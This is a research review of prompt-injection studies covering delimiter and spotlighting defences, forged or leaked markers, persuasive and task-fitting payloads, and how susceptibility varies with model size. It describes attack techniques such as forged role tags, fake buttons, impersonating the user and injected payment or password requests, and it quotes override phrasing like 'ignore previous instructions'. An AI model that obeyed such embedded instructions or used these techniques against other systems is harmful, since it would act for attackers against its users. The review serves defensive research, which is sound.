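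Whetlan's test comes from one person's blog post and wasn't peer-reviewed, but its average effect is close to what the two research teams found. Measured in odds, as in the toy calculation, markers and their rule made a successful attack less likely by a factor of about 3.5 on GPT-3.5-Turbo in the Microsoft test, 4 in INFUSE and 5.6 in Whetlan's. These factors contribute −1.3 to −1.7 to the log-odds. The agreement is partly luck, since the three tests used different models, payloads and definitions of success. An average also describes a model like Grok 3-mini-fast poorly, because its odds of obeying the payload fell to zero.

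### How the wording of the rule changes the result

Whetlan tried two main versions of the rule accompanying the markers. The strict rule briefly told the model to treat the text between the markers as data and ignore anything in it that looked like an instruction. The contextual rule explained why, telling the model that the document came from an untrusted source and might contain text designed to manipulate it.

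The strict rule did better, with 96.3% resistance against 89.1%. On Kimi the gap was enormous: 97.8% against 50%. Kimi's 73.9% in the table is the plain average of these two figures and describes neither. With the strict rule it did as well as GPT-4o's overall figure, so the ranking of models depends partly on which rule they received. (The overall numbers don't quite fit together. The average of 96.3% and 89.1% is 92.7%, not the reported 89.7%, and the post doesn't account for the difference.)

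Whetlan suggests that a longer rule may leave more room for interpretation, or may prompt some models to do what it warns against, but doesn't claim to know. Another possible explanation is the scoring. A model that has just read a warning about manipulation may be more likely to pass the warning on to the reader and quote the canary as evidence, which counts as a successful attack. Reading the failed summaries in the published records would test this.

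INFUSE also showed that wording matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the markers. Its most effective defence, instructional hardening, cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, about 11 points lower than with delimiter isolation. This defence put brackets around the user's task, told the agent to follow only what was inside them, and reminded it of this after everything it read.

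Both defences combined markers with a repeated rule, but they marked different text. A rule to trust only one marked passage has the practical advantage of covering anything the agent reads later, including text the application failed to mark. However, its effect on ordinary tasks was uneven, with completion rising by 42.4 points on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and falling by 16.9 points on Gemma-3-12B.

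Reminders do not work on every model. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences, including a handwritten reminder, on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one benchmark, AlpacaFarm, the reminder cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.5% to 29.8%. The rate fell only from 89.9% to 75.0% on Falcon3-7B, and it rose slightly on Qwen2.5-7B, from 93.8% to 94.7%.

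Zhao and colleagues argue that separating instructions from data doesn't by itself make a model respect the boundary, so they trained the markers instead. They added four tokens to mark the start and end of the trusted instructions and of the untrusted data, and adjusted only the numbers that represent these tokens inside the model. With the trained markers, the attack success rate on AlpacaFarm was 0% for all four models.

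The tokens' position mattered as well as their training. When the team trained four such tokens but put them at the start of the prompt, 23.1% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, compared with 0.5% when it used the same training method with the tokens at the boundaries. This is good evidence that a model can use a boundary once the tokens marking it have been trained.

The 0% result is less impressive because the training data included some of the same types of attack as the test. On CyberSecEval2, a benchmark with its own attacks, attacks succeeded 1.8% to 12.7% of the time against the trained markers.

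### What random markers prevent

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues measured how much it helps to use markers an attacker can't guess, although their attack plants false data rather than instructions. For example, text in the body of an email might imitate the format in which the software lists emails, so that it looks to the model like a second message from somebody the user trusts.

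The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the data was in JSON, the forgeries succeeded 31–43% of the time. They then added six random characters to the name of every genuine field and told the model to trust only fields with those characters. The success rate fell to 0–3%.

Web pages gave a similar result when the attacker did not have the right identifier. A fake button with the same identification number as a real one fooled the models in 33–100% of attempts, and random identifiers reduced this to 0%. But attackers who had the right identifier succeeded in 60–100% of attempts. On Claude Opus 4.5 the rate was 73%, compared with 33% without random identifiers. It seems that a leaked marker can make a forgery more convincing than it would be without the defence. On JSON, by contrast, the rate stayed at 3% or less even when the attacker guessed correctly.

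Choi and colleagues also found that a forged delimiter can work without exactly matching the real one. On GPT-5.2, they replaced JSON's quotation marks with curly quotes and with dollar signs, and 39–43% of these forgeries still worked, though a conventional parser would have rejected them. So stripping out exact copies of a fixed marker, the fix Willison had acknowledged, leaves near copies that may still work. Choi and colleagues tried removing everything that looked like a delimiter, which stopped most attacks but also destroyed web addresses and file paths that the models needed.

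A model can leak its boundary markers in its reply. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) compared markers drawn from a fixed pool with markers newly generated for each request. When the payload asked Llama-3.3-70B to repeat its markers, the model did so every time under both schemes. A leaked marker from the pool will appear again in later requests, but a newly generated one is useless to an attacker after the request that revealed it.

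### What random markers leave open

In another of Dorzhiev and Liu's tests, a payload with disguised spelling and an urgent tone succeeded in 88 of 100 runs on Llama-3.3-70B with pooled markers and in 38 with fresh ones. They reasonably credit the fresh markers with the improvement, but their unpredictability can't easily explain it, because the payload was a fixed text that did not use a marker leaked earlier.

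The appearance of the markers may have mattered more. The fresh ones were long strings labelled "BEGIN" and "END". *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), which introduced the pool, reports that long ASCII markers with such labels worked best and that emoji markers never brought injection success below 10%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same payload succeeded in 45 runs with pooled markers and 38 with fresh ones, a difference that could be chance. Dorzhiev and Liu reported no attack runs without markers, so their figures don't measure how much either scheme helped.

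The 38% is the more important number. That payload was an instruction inside the boundary, like the heron sentence in the committee's minutes, with no real or fake closing marker. Random markers don't affect such an instruction. The markers also change with every request, so the model gets slightly different tokens each time, and the same payload can fail on one request and work on the next, even at temperature 0.

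Whetlan's results by attack type also showed no visible advantage for attackers who knew the closing marker. Payloads that contained the real marker succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 13.7% for blunt orders to ignore all instructions and 11.2% for slow drift.

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, found much the same on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in prompts without a delimiter rule. A bare instruction hidden in a document worked nearly every time, so forged role tags could add little. On GPT-4o mini, some forged tags did make a difference. When the template software scrambled the angle brackets in imitation Llama 3 tags, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 12%. The software did not alter role labels made of a word and a colon, and attacks using those labels succeeded 100% of the time.

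*PARSE* (2026) describes spotlighting as effective against obvious injections but no help when a payload imitates the document's own content. The second claim is a little too strong, because the marker still shows that the payload belongs to the document, which may be enough for a summariser. But an agent has to rely on some of what it reads, and a marker around the entire document doesn't show which parts it can trust. Choi and colleagues saw this problem when they added random field names to a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo. Their false-data attacks still succeeded 28.7% of the time, down from 49.1%. Many of the attacks that still worked had added an extra item to a list, such as a fake payment among real ones, and the agent added up the whole list without checking the field names.

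*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the objection formal. It treats a marking as any function that never turns two different documents into the same marked text, a condition that delimiters, datamarking and base64 can all meet. Such a marking loses no information, so for any model that obeys a payload in plain text, there is a possible model that obeys it in marked text. Even an elaborate marking therefore protects only under an assumption about the model. Like Willison's argument, the proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often real models fail.

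### What a keyword test can measure

A test with a fixed keyword payload is easy to run and repeat, because software can check for the keyword and every defence faces the same documents. Hines and colleagues found the absolute attack success rates hard to interpret, since they varied with the task, and preferred to compare defences within a test. Such comparisons are the safest use of their figures. We can be fairly confident that datamarking beat delimiters on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not that 3.1% of real attacks would get through.

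An injection's success depends on the instruction in the payload. Rashidi used the same scenarios and forged boundaries for two goals: making the model print a meaningless code, and making it reveal a secret that the developer had told it to protect. With the document inserted unaltered, GPT-3.5 Turbo printed the code in 97% of trials and revealed the secret in 33%, compared with 96% and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini and 68% and 13% for GPT-4o mini. Models have little reason to refuse to print a harmless word, so a test that checks only for that word can overstate the danger of attacks with plainly harmful goals.

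Testing with a fixed payload can also understate the danger. A demand to forget everything and print one word is about as conspicuous as an injection can be, because it has nothing to do with the task and gives no reason to comply. A model can learn to reject that pattern and still follow an injected request that fits the document.

When Hines and colleagues put a few examples of injections and good replies into the system prompt, the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped below 5%. They distrusted the result because the examples resembled the test attacks. Developers may have trained newer models on many similar attacks, so a low success rate for an old payload could reflect the same overlap.

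Testing a delimiter on many documents doesn't show how well it stops kinds of attack that the documents don't contain. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3%. But the 1,000 documents in the Microsoft test contained variations on one idea, so that estimate applies only to further variations on the same idea.

INFUSE uses more varied and more realistic payloads, but they are also handwritten and not adapted to the model under test. In all these tests, a defence that stops 95 of 100 payloads scores 95%, even though an attacker who can try all 100 needs only one of the other five to succeed.

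## Tests of persuasive wording

Most payloads in the delimiter tests were blunt orders. To find out whether a payload that gives a reason gets past the markers more easily, researchers have to word the same malicious request both plainly and persuasively, and try each version with and without markers. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) made this comparison in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* while testing their own defence against several others, including delimiters.

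### One request in three wordings

The runs used AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software. After each attack, it checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as emailing an outside address. It can put different text around the same request, so researchers can use it to compare wordings.

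Yu, Cheng and Liu used three of these wordings. "Direct" presents the request as a to-do note. "Ignore previous" tells the agent to drop its instructions and carry out the request instead. "Important Messages" is more elaborate. It uses a tag to present the text as a notice, claims to come from the user, and addresses the model by name. It then asks the model to do one extra job before returning to the user's task.

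These are the attack success rates on three open models at temperature 0, with and without delimiters around the tool results:

| Model | Payload | No defence | Delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Direct | 2.21% | 1.37% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Ignore previous | 3.06% | 1.37% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Important Messages | 26.45% | 23.29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Direct | 6.64% | 4.43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Ignore previous | 13.07% | 9.27% |
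| Llama-3.1-70B | Important Messages | 22.23% | 13.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | Direct | 3.90% | 3.90% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ignore previous | 7.59% | 4.64% |
| Qwen3-32B | Important Messages | 29.82% | 25.08% |

The attack's wording affected its success rate far more than the delimiters did. Without a defence, "Important Messages" succeeded 12 times as often as the direct command on gpt-oss-120b, nearly 8 times as often on Qwen and more than 3 times as often on Llama. On every model, it succeeded more often against delimiters than the direct command did without a defence.

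Delimiters were not consistently better at stopping plain commands than persuasive ones. On gpt-oss-120b, they prevented 38% of the successful direct attacks and only 12% of the successful "Important Messages" attacks. On Llama and Qwen, they prevented a larger share of the "Important Messages" attacks than of the direct ones (41% versus 33% on Llama, and 16% versus 0% on Qwen).

The direct command also succeeded too rarely for a reliable comparison. The percentages are consistent with about 950 attacks per cell, so on gpt-oss-120b the command worked about 21 times without delimiters and 13 times with them. On all three models, the delimiters' effects on the two payloads, measured in odds, differ by no more than chance would produce.

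The delimiters were also weak to begin with, lowering the log-odds of success for "Important Messages" by only 0.2 to 0.6, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 in the three tests of markers discussed earlier. Another simple defence, repeating the user's request after the tool output, did better on all three models and cut the success rate for "Important Messages" to between 12% and 17%.

### What counts as persuasion

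"Important Messages" combines several tricks, so its success doesn't show which of them worked. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, provide a taxonomy for analyzing such payloads, called PIAtlas. It holds the attacker's request fixed and sorts payloads by which other part of the text the attacker changes to get the model to comply.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
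| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | A fake role tag |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Encoding the request |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency |
| Scenario framing | The situation in which the model judges the request | A fictional world |
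| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Forbidding a refusal |

Persuasive payloads belong mainly to PIAtlas's social engineering class, which includes seven techniques: claims of authority, emotional appeals, urgency and threats, pretexts, commitment, social proof (telling the model that others have already complied), and argument or obligation.

Damianakis and Psounis sort the elements of "Important Messages" into three classes: the notice tag is structural spoofing, impersonating the user is social engineering, and adding a step to the user's task is instruction manipulation.

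Whether posing as the user counts as social engineering is debatable. PIAtlas classifies attacks by form, so a claim of authority counts as spoofing if it is written as a tag and as social engineering if it is written as a sentence. But in probe experiments by Ye and colleagues, such a sentence shifted a model's hidden states in the same direction as a real user tag, so it may work by impersonating the user rather than by giving the model a reason to comply. Classifying texts can't settle this, and PIAtlas describes its six classes as a heuristic approximation.

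They then used a language model to label 8,663 attack templates, meaning payloads with the specific request removed. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant that had working defences. On a sample of 300 templates, the model's labels agreed closely with the first author's. Social engineering appeared in 29% of the benchmark templates and 67% of the competition ones.

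Two widely used agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, contained no social engineering, so a low attack success rate on either doesn't show whether persuasive payloads work. The competition figure is also limited evidence, because it measures what attackers chose to try, and only about 2% of the distinct entries to this competition and a similar one achieved their objective.

Of AgentDojo's 36 labelled templates, 94% use structural spoofing and 89% use social engineering, so at least 83% use both. A researcher who runs only these standard templates can't separate the effect of giving the model a reason to comply from the effect of faking the instruction's source.

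### Seven principles of influence

Psychologists who study persuasion often use Robert Cialdini's list of seven principles. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, used the list to write payloads for agents that browse the web.

The agents worked on 18 tasks, such as reading reviews or checking a candidate's profile, on copies of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. The researchers planted text in places an outsider could edit and tried to get the agent to click a button or link. A click counted as a successful attack, because the attacker would control the next page the agent read. Each of the 35 texts combined one of Cialdini's principles with one of five technical tricks, such as supplying ready-made reasoning steps.

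Across six models, the attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. The rate ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1.

The paper's figures for the individual principles are easy to misread. It gives social proof 18.1%, which is the share of the 948 successful attacks that used social proof. It is not the share of social proof attacks that succeeded. Each principle had the same number of runs, 540, so the success rates follow by division:

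| Principle | Typical claim in the payload | Share of successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Others have completed this step | 18.1% | 32% |
| Consistency | You have always clicked here | 17.9% | 31% |
| Reciprocity | I will return the favour | 14.1% | 25% |
| Scarcity | Access expires soon | 13.7% | 24% |
| Authority | An admin policy requires it | 13.7% | 24% |
| Liking | I made you a shortcut | 11.9% | 21% |
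| Unity | We are on the same team | 10.4% | 18% |

With 540 runs each, the gap between social proof and unity is too large to be chance, but the order in the middle of the table could easily change in another test. The order also differed between models. Authority worked most often on DeepSeek-R1, reciprocity on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and social proof and consistency on GPT-5.

The more serious limitation is that every payload used one of the principles, so without a plain version for comparison, we can't tell whether any of them helped. Most of the sample wordings also suggest that clicking leads to the content the user asked for, so a bare "click here to read the reviews" might have worked just as well. In one published trace, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that the planted button would reveal the rest of an email, then clicked it.

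Other traces suggest that models react differently to different kinds of reasons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted a fake admin notice so it could read some restaurant reviews, but on a related task it told the user that a friendly "shortcut" was suspicious. The researchers picked these traces as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often either reaction occurs.

Whether the agent saw a button or a link affected injection success more than the persuasion principle did. In a paired test, Korgul and colleagues used the same 35 texts and the same email task, and changed only whether the agent saw a button or a link. On Claude Sonnet 3.7 and gpt-oss-120b, injections succeeded 46% of the time with buttons and 6% with links. On Gemini, they succeeded 66% of the time with buttons and 9% with links. The success rates of the most and least effective principles differed by only 14 percentage points.

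Meincke and colleagues used a better control when they tested the same seven principles on chat models, in a study published in PNAS in 2026. An earlier version of the study compared persuasive requests to GPT-4o mini with matched plain ones over 28,000 conversations. The model complied with objectionable requests, such as a request to insult the user, 72% of the time when the wording was persuasive and 33% when it was plain.

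That is strong evidence that wording can change a chat model's willingness to comply with a request. But the requests came directly from the user, whom the model is supposed to listen to, and the prompts contained no delimited text and no rule against obeying it. A reason that persuades the model when the user gives it might have no effect when a third party puts it in delimited text.

### Reasons taken from the user's own conversation

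An attacker can also use a real event to justify the instruction in a payload. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read but not alter an earlier conversation between a user and an agent, and who can later plant a single message where the agent will find it. For instance, if the user had complained about a failed transfer, the message could mention the failure and present a transfer to the attacker as the fix.

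The researchers wrote these messages in three styles. One made the action sound important, one made it sound urgent, and one claimed that something bad would follow if the agent did nothing. They compared each with a low-key version that cited nothing from the conversation.

On InjecAgent, each of the three styles raised the attack success rate by 40 to 47 percentage points across 198 matched cases. On AgentDojo, across 74 cases, the urgent style raised it by 14.9 points (95% interval 1.4 to 28.4), and the other two made almost no difference. A style that works in one environment therefore may not work in another.

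The best choice of reason also varied by model. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, urgent messages that cited an event from the user's task succeeded 84.0% of the time, while urgent messages built on two other selections from the conversation succeeded 37.5% and 42.4% of the time. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rates for the same three combinations were all between 37.9% and 44.2%.

Han and colleagues also tested delimiters, in a design that separates the borrowed facts from the persuasive framing. These are the attack success rates on AgentDojo:

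| Payload | No defence | Delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24.6% | 5.2% |
| Facts from the conversation only | 29.5% | 11.6% |
| Persuasive framing only | 38.0% | 22.1% |
| Facts and framing | 44.6% | 27.6% |

Framing increased the injection's odds of success more than facts did, with or without delimiters. The delimiters were also much less effective against improved payloads. They cut the odds of success by a factor of about 6 for the default payload, but only about 2 for the payload with both facts and framing.

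If the rule and the persuasive cue had acted independently, as in the toy calculation, the delimiters would have cut the odds of success by the same factor for every payload, and the strongest payload would have succeeded about 12% of the time instead of 27.6%. Persuasion therefore seems to have both raised the chance of obedience and weakened the rule against it.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attacks, which the paper doesn't report for these cells. With 200 independent attacks in each cell, the difference between the two factors would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is fairly convincing. With 74, the number in the matched AgentDojo comparison, it would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

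The other four defences in the test, two detectors and two changes to the prompt, also cut the odds less for the strongest payload than for the default one. This is some support, but the five comparisons aren't independent because they share the same undefended runs. The results of Yu, Cheng and Liu, who had far more attacks, showed no consistent weakening.

(The abstract of *ContextLure* claims an attack success rate of 67.4% on AgentDojo, which seems to be a mistake. In the paper's main results table, 67.4% is the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack, and the attack success rate is 33.8%.)

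### Requests that fit the user's task

Citing the user's conversation gives the model a reason to comply, but it also makes the attacker's request look like part of what the user wanted, and that resemblance might matter more than the reason.

Korgul and colleagues tested a small change of wording by replacing generic phrases in the payloads for two of their tasks with specific ones. For example, a button that had offered access to "the content" now offered the meeting details. They changed at most a fifth of the text and did not change the persuasion principle or the technical trick. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on the food delivery task.

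The gains varied by model and task. The attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 8.6% to 42.9% on the calendar task but fell slightly on the food delivery task, from 22.9% to 20.0%. The rate against GPT-5 hardly changed on either. The researchers warn against generalising from two tasks. They also describe these as the two most vulnerable, which is odd because the generic payloads succeeded on them 3.3% and 6.7% of the time, far below the benchmark's average of 25%.

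Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, studied what the injection requests instead of how it is worded. Their software adds injections to benchmarks that measure how well agents do ordinary work. Some injections redirect an action the user already wants. In one example, the user asks the agent to collect shares of a dinner bill, and the injection is meant to make it request $300 from a friend who owes $31. Other injections add a new action, such as sending the user's password to someone.

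On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone apps, injections that changed an action the agent was already going to take succeeded more often than injections that added a new one when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A payment request with the wrong amount looks almost the same as the one the agent was about to make, while a message containing a password is unrelated to the task.

The comparison is suggestive at best. The AppWorld set contains 36 attacks that redirect an action and only 15 that add one, and the two groups differ in how harmful the requested actions are. A model might refuse to send a password because passwords are sensitive, regardless of the task. Rashidi's two goals also differed in harmfulness.

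Placing the payload in text the agent needed for the task, rather than in text it came across by chance, made no consistent difference. So if task fit matters, the fit of the requested action probably matters more than where the request appears.

These attacks were harder to stop than fixed payloads because a second model had rewritten each one up to 12 times to improve it. Spotlighting still cut their success rate from 50.0% to 25.0% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 20.0% on VitaBench, a customer service benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 37.8%, a difference of three attacks out of 45 that may be due to chance.

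The more closely a payload relates to the agent's task, the harder it also becomes to say what counts as an injection. For example, an applicant who claims expertise in AI security on a CV is trying to persuade the agent screening applications, which is a CV's normal purpose. Wang and colleagues count such text as an attack only if it goes beyond what its author is entitled to claim or decide, for instance by telling the agent to hire the candidate or by inventing an approval from the personnel department. Without a rule like this, a benchmark would count ordinary self-promotion as a security failure.

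Dave Fisher ran an informal test of task fit on 42 models and posted the results on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in August 2026. Requests compatible with the user's task succeeded in 88.5% of trials, compared with 34.4% for requests to abandon the task. Varying the payload's tone changed the success rate by only about 4 points.

The 54-point gap is large, but the true gap is probably smaller because Fisher's scoring favoured the compatible requests. Each cell also had only six trials, which is too few to rank individual models. A model that complied in all six could have a true compliance rate as low as 54%. The post is not peer-reviewed, and one of its two versions on LessWrong has an automated rejection notice.

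### Reason, voice or request

The "Important Messages" prompt gives the model a reason, is written as if by the user and leaves the user's task intact. It is also much longer than the direct command. Any of these differences could explain its success.

The idea that injections succeed more often when the request fits the task has the most varied support, from the reworded buttons, the altered payments and Fisher's compatible requests. None of these results is strong alone, but they have different flaws. The effect would also make sense, because an instruction that seems related to the task passes the relevance check that OpenAI asks its models to make.

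The evidence on impersonation is less varied but includes a better experiment. Ye and colleagues forged a model's reasoning and found that the forgery's success depended far more on its style than on whether its justification was absurd or plausible. A payload that imitates a person may work differently, because a model might weigh that person's reasons in a way that it doesn't weigh what it takes to be its own conclusions.

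The evidence that reasons work by themselves is the weakest. The web test did not compare Cialdini's principles with a plain version, and two of the three persuasive styles in *ContextLure* had no effect on AgentDojo. The main evidence that reasons do work is the large gains on InjecAgent, but those payloads also cited the user's conversation, so the effect of the reason can't be separated from the effect of the link to the task. My best guess is that a reason helps mainly when it makes the request look like part of the user's task.

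Such a test would keep the attacker's goal fixed and vary everything else separately. In the village hall minutes, for example, the planted sentence could ask for a limerick after the summary or instead of it. It could give a reason, perhaps that the chair wants to cheer people up, or give none, and it could sound like the user or like the rest of the minutes. These choices make eight versions, and a ninth with neutral padding would show whether length alone has an effect.

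The researcher would run all nine versions with and without markers, on many documents, and count every reply that contains a limerick as a success. Using one scoring rule throughout avoids the bias in Fisher's test. A second experiment would need a request that models have some reason to refuse.

With 200 attacks in each of the 18 cells, the test would take 3,600 runs per model. Yu, Cheng and Liu ran about 5,700 on each model to compare delimiters against no defence, so a test of this size is feasible.

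## Comparisons across model size

A small model can be harder to inject than a large one, because following an injected instruction is itself a task, and a model too weak to notice the instruction can't obey it. People usually guess that small models are the easiest to inject because larger models do better at nearly every task.

### Two abilities that grow together

Larger models are better at noticing and carrying out commands buried in a document, which helps an attacker, but they are also better at applying a rule such as "obey nothing between the markers". Whether a larger model is safer depends on which ability improves more with size.

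Suppose that, without any rule, a model would carry out a share *c* of the payloads it reads, and that the rule stops a share *r* of those. The attack success rate is then

ASR = *c*(1 − *r*)

The table applies this to invented models of three sizes. Each cell multiplies *c* by 1 − *r*.

| Case | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated payload, rule-following improves quickly with size | 20% × 90% = 18% | 80% × 70% = 56% | 98% × 20% = 20% |
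| Complicated payload, rule-following improves slowly with size | 20% × 90% = 18% | 80% × 85% = 68% | 98% × 80% = 78% |
| Simple payload, rule-following improves quickly with size | 95% × 90% = 86% | 98% × 70% = 69% | 99% × 20% = 20% |

As model size increases, the injection success rate rises and then falls in the first row, rises in the second, and falls in the third. The first and third rows describe the same three models, and their curves differ only because even the small model can carry out the simple payload used in the third row. A researcher who tested the complicated payload on only the small and medium models would conclude that larger models are less safe, but would conclude the opposite from testing only the medium and large models.

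### Early tests in which larger models did worse

Early evidence against the common belief came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues analysed the 11 winning entries, including a prompt injection task with 1,000 examples. Each prompt told the model to repeat or capitalise a series of sentences and not to follow instructions in them. It then gave several worked examples, followed by a sentence containing a command, such as to ignore the instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The prompt labelled each sentence as input but put no closing marker after it.

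The contest measured loss instead of counting how often a model obeyed. If a model gives probability *p* to the correct continuation, the loss is −ln *p*, so a perfect model has a loss of 0. In the Seven Dwarves example, the correct continuation is "Ignore", because the model should copy the sentence.

The smallest models had high loss, apparently because they couldn't even do the copying task. Loss fell as training compute grew to about 10²¹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations during training), then rose again in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues think models past this point were good enough at following instructions to follow the injected ones too. At large scale, the models with the highest loss were in two series that developers had tuned to be helpful or follow instructions, OpenAI's GPT-3 FeedME and Anthropic's RLHF models.

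The turning point, 10²¹ training operations, is low by today's standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters reaches that point after about 170 billion tokens. Recent models of that size often train on two trillion tokens or more, which takes more than 10²² operations. So even the smallest models in the 2026 tests have probably passed the point where loss turned upwards in 2023.

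Loss can rise without changing what a model writes. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the correct word is still the most likely one, so a model at temperature 0 would still write it. The contest therefore shows that larger models gave the correct answer less probability, but not how often they would have obeyed the injected instruction.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, asked models from six families to translate questions, each preceded by a sentence telling the model to answer the question instead. They measured the share of outputs that ended with a question mark, because a translated question ends with one and an answer usually doesn't.

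Without prompt injection, larger models translated better in most families. With it, GPT-3 and the first InstructGPT models translated English into German or French best at the middle sizes, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and far worse at 175 billion. Two later models of the same size as the largest, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on code may have helped.

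Among the chat versions of Llama 2, the attack worked best on the 13B model and less well on the 7B and 70B models, matching the hump in the toy calculation, although ordinary translation improved steadily with size. The untuned Llama 2 models got worse with each increase in size when the prompt contained no example, but adding one worked translation removed that steady decline.

Instruction tuning was therefore associated with worse results in the contest and, in some model families, better results here. Both results are possible because tuning can teach a model to follow instructions in general or to work out which instruction it should follow. Early tuning may have taught mostly general instruction-following.

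The question-mark score also had faults. When the untuned Llama 2 models had to translate from English without an example, they often just repeated the English question, which counted as a success. A sudden drop in the T5 models' scores was caused by blank output. Sun and Miceli-Barone also report that attacks worked more often when the question and the attack were in English, presumably the most common language in the models' training data. On average, 48.6% of attacked outputs from English to German passed, compared with 62.9% from German to English. But the averages from English include the T5 models, which couldn't translate in the other direction, so part of the gap may come from averaging over different sets of models.

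### Rankers

Search engines can use a language model as a ranker, which reads several documents and picks the one most relevant to a query. An attacker who controls one of the documents can add text to make the model pick it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried two such payloads on several sizes of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. One was an instruction to name the attacker's document, and the other redefined what counts as relevant. An attack succeeded if the model picked a document with the payload after passing over the clean version.

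These are the success rates when the model chose between two documents and the payload came at the end of one, with 4,096 comparisons per cell:

| Model | Direct order | Redefined relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
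| Qwen 3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |

In Gemma 3, larger models were mostly easier to attack, though the trend reversed at 27B. Qwen 3 showed no such pattern. The direct order worked at least about 90% of the time at every size, so size could make little difference. A harder payload, redefined relevance, avoided this ceiling effect. Its success rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3% between the two smallest Qwen models, then rose to 98.2% at 14B.

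Some of the 0.6B model's 75.3% may reflect unreliability rather than obedience. A model that picked one of two documents at random each time would still switch to the attacker's document in half of the comparisons.

By contrast, Gemma 3 1B seems safe only because it couldn't rank search results even without an attack, so an attacker had nothing to gain by redirecting it. Yin and colleagues also gave each model the top 100 results of an ordinary keyword search to reorder, and scored the top ten from 0 to 1. The keyword search alone scored 0.506, but the score fell to 0.233 after Gemma 3 1B reordered the results. Attacks changed that lower score by less than 0.002 on average.

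Not every resistant small model can be dismissed this way, though. Flan-T5-Large, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.660 on the same test and kept that score under attack. In the tests where it produced valid answers, the payloads succeeded about 3% of the time on average. Flan-T5 uses an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues credit this design with the resistance, but Flan-T5 was also trained quite differently from Qwen and Gemma, so the cause isn't settled.

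In their results for the Qwen3 family, at least, total parameter count was a better guide to attack success than active parameter count. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Attacks on it succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, about as often as on the ordinary 32B model (83.6%) and about twice as often as on the 1.7B model (43.5%).

Another result is a reason for caution about small bumps in any of these curves. Yin and colleagues repeated an earlier study by Qian and colleagues and mostly got similar numbers. But when the model chose among four documents and the payload was a direct order, Qian's team had found a fall from 92.1% at 1.7B to 71.6% at 8B. The repeat used the same two models and the same attack, and found a rise from 73.0% to 87.2%. Yin and colleagues attributed this reversal to subtle differences in the computing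 environment.

### The Qwen 2.5 scan

Yu and colleagues mainly used Qwen 2.5 7B for their experiments with edited hidden states, but they also measured attack success at five sizes of the Qwen 2.5 family. They used 480 prompts built from 40 payloads, six templates and two kinds of harmless data, and checked how well each model did the ordinary task on clean prompts.

| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary task | Attack success rate |
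|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, quantised | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

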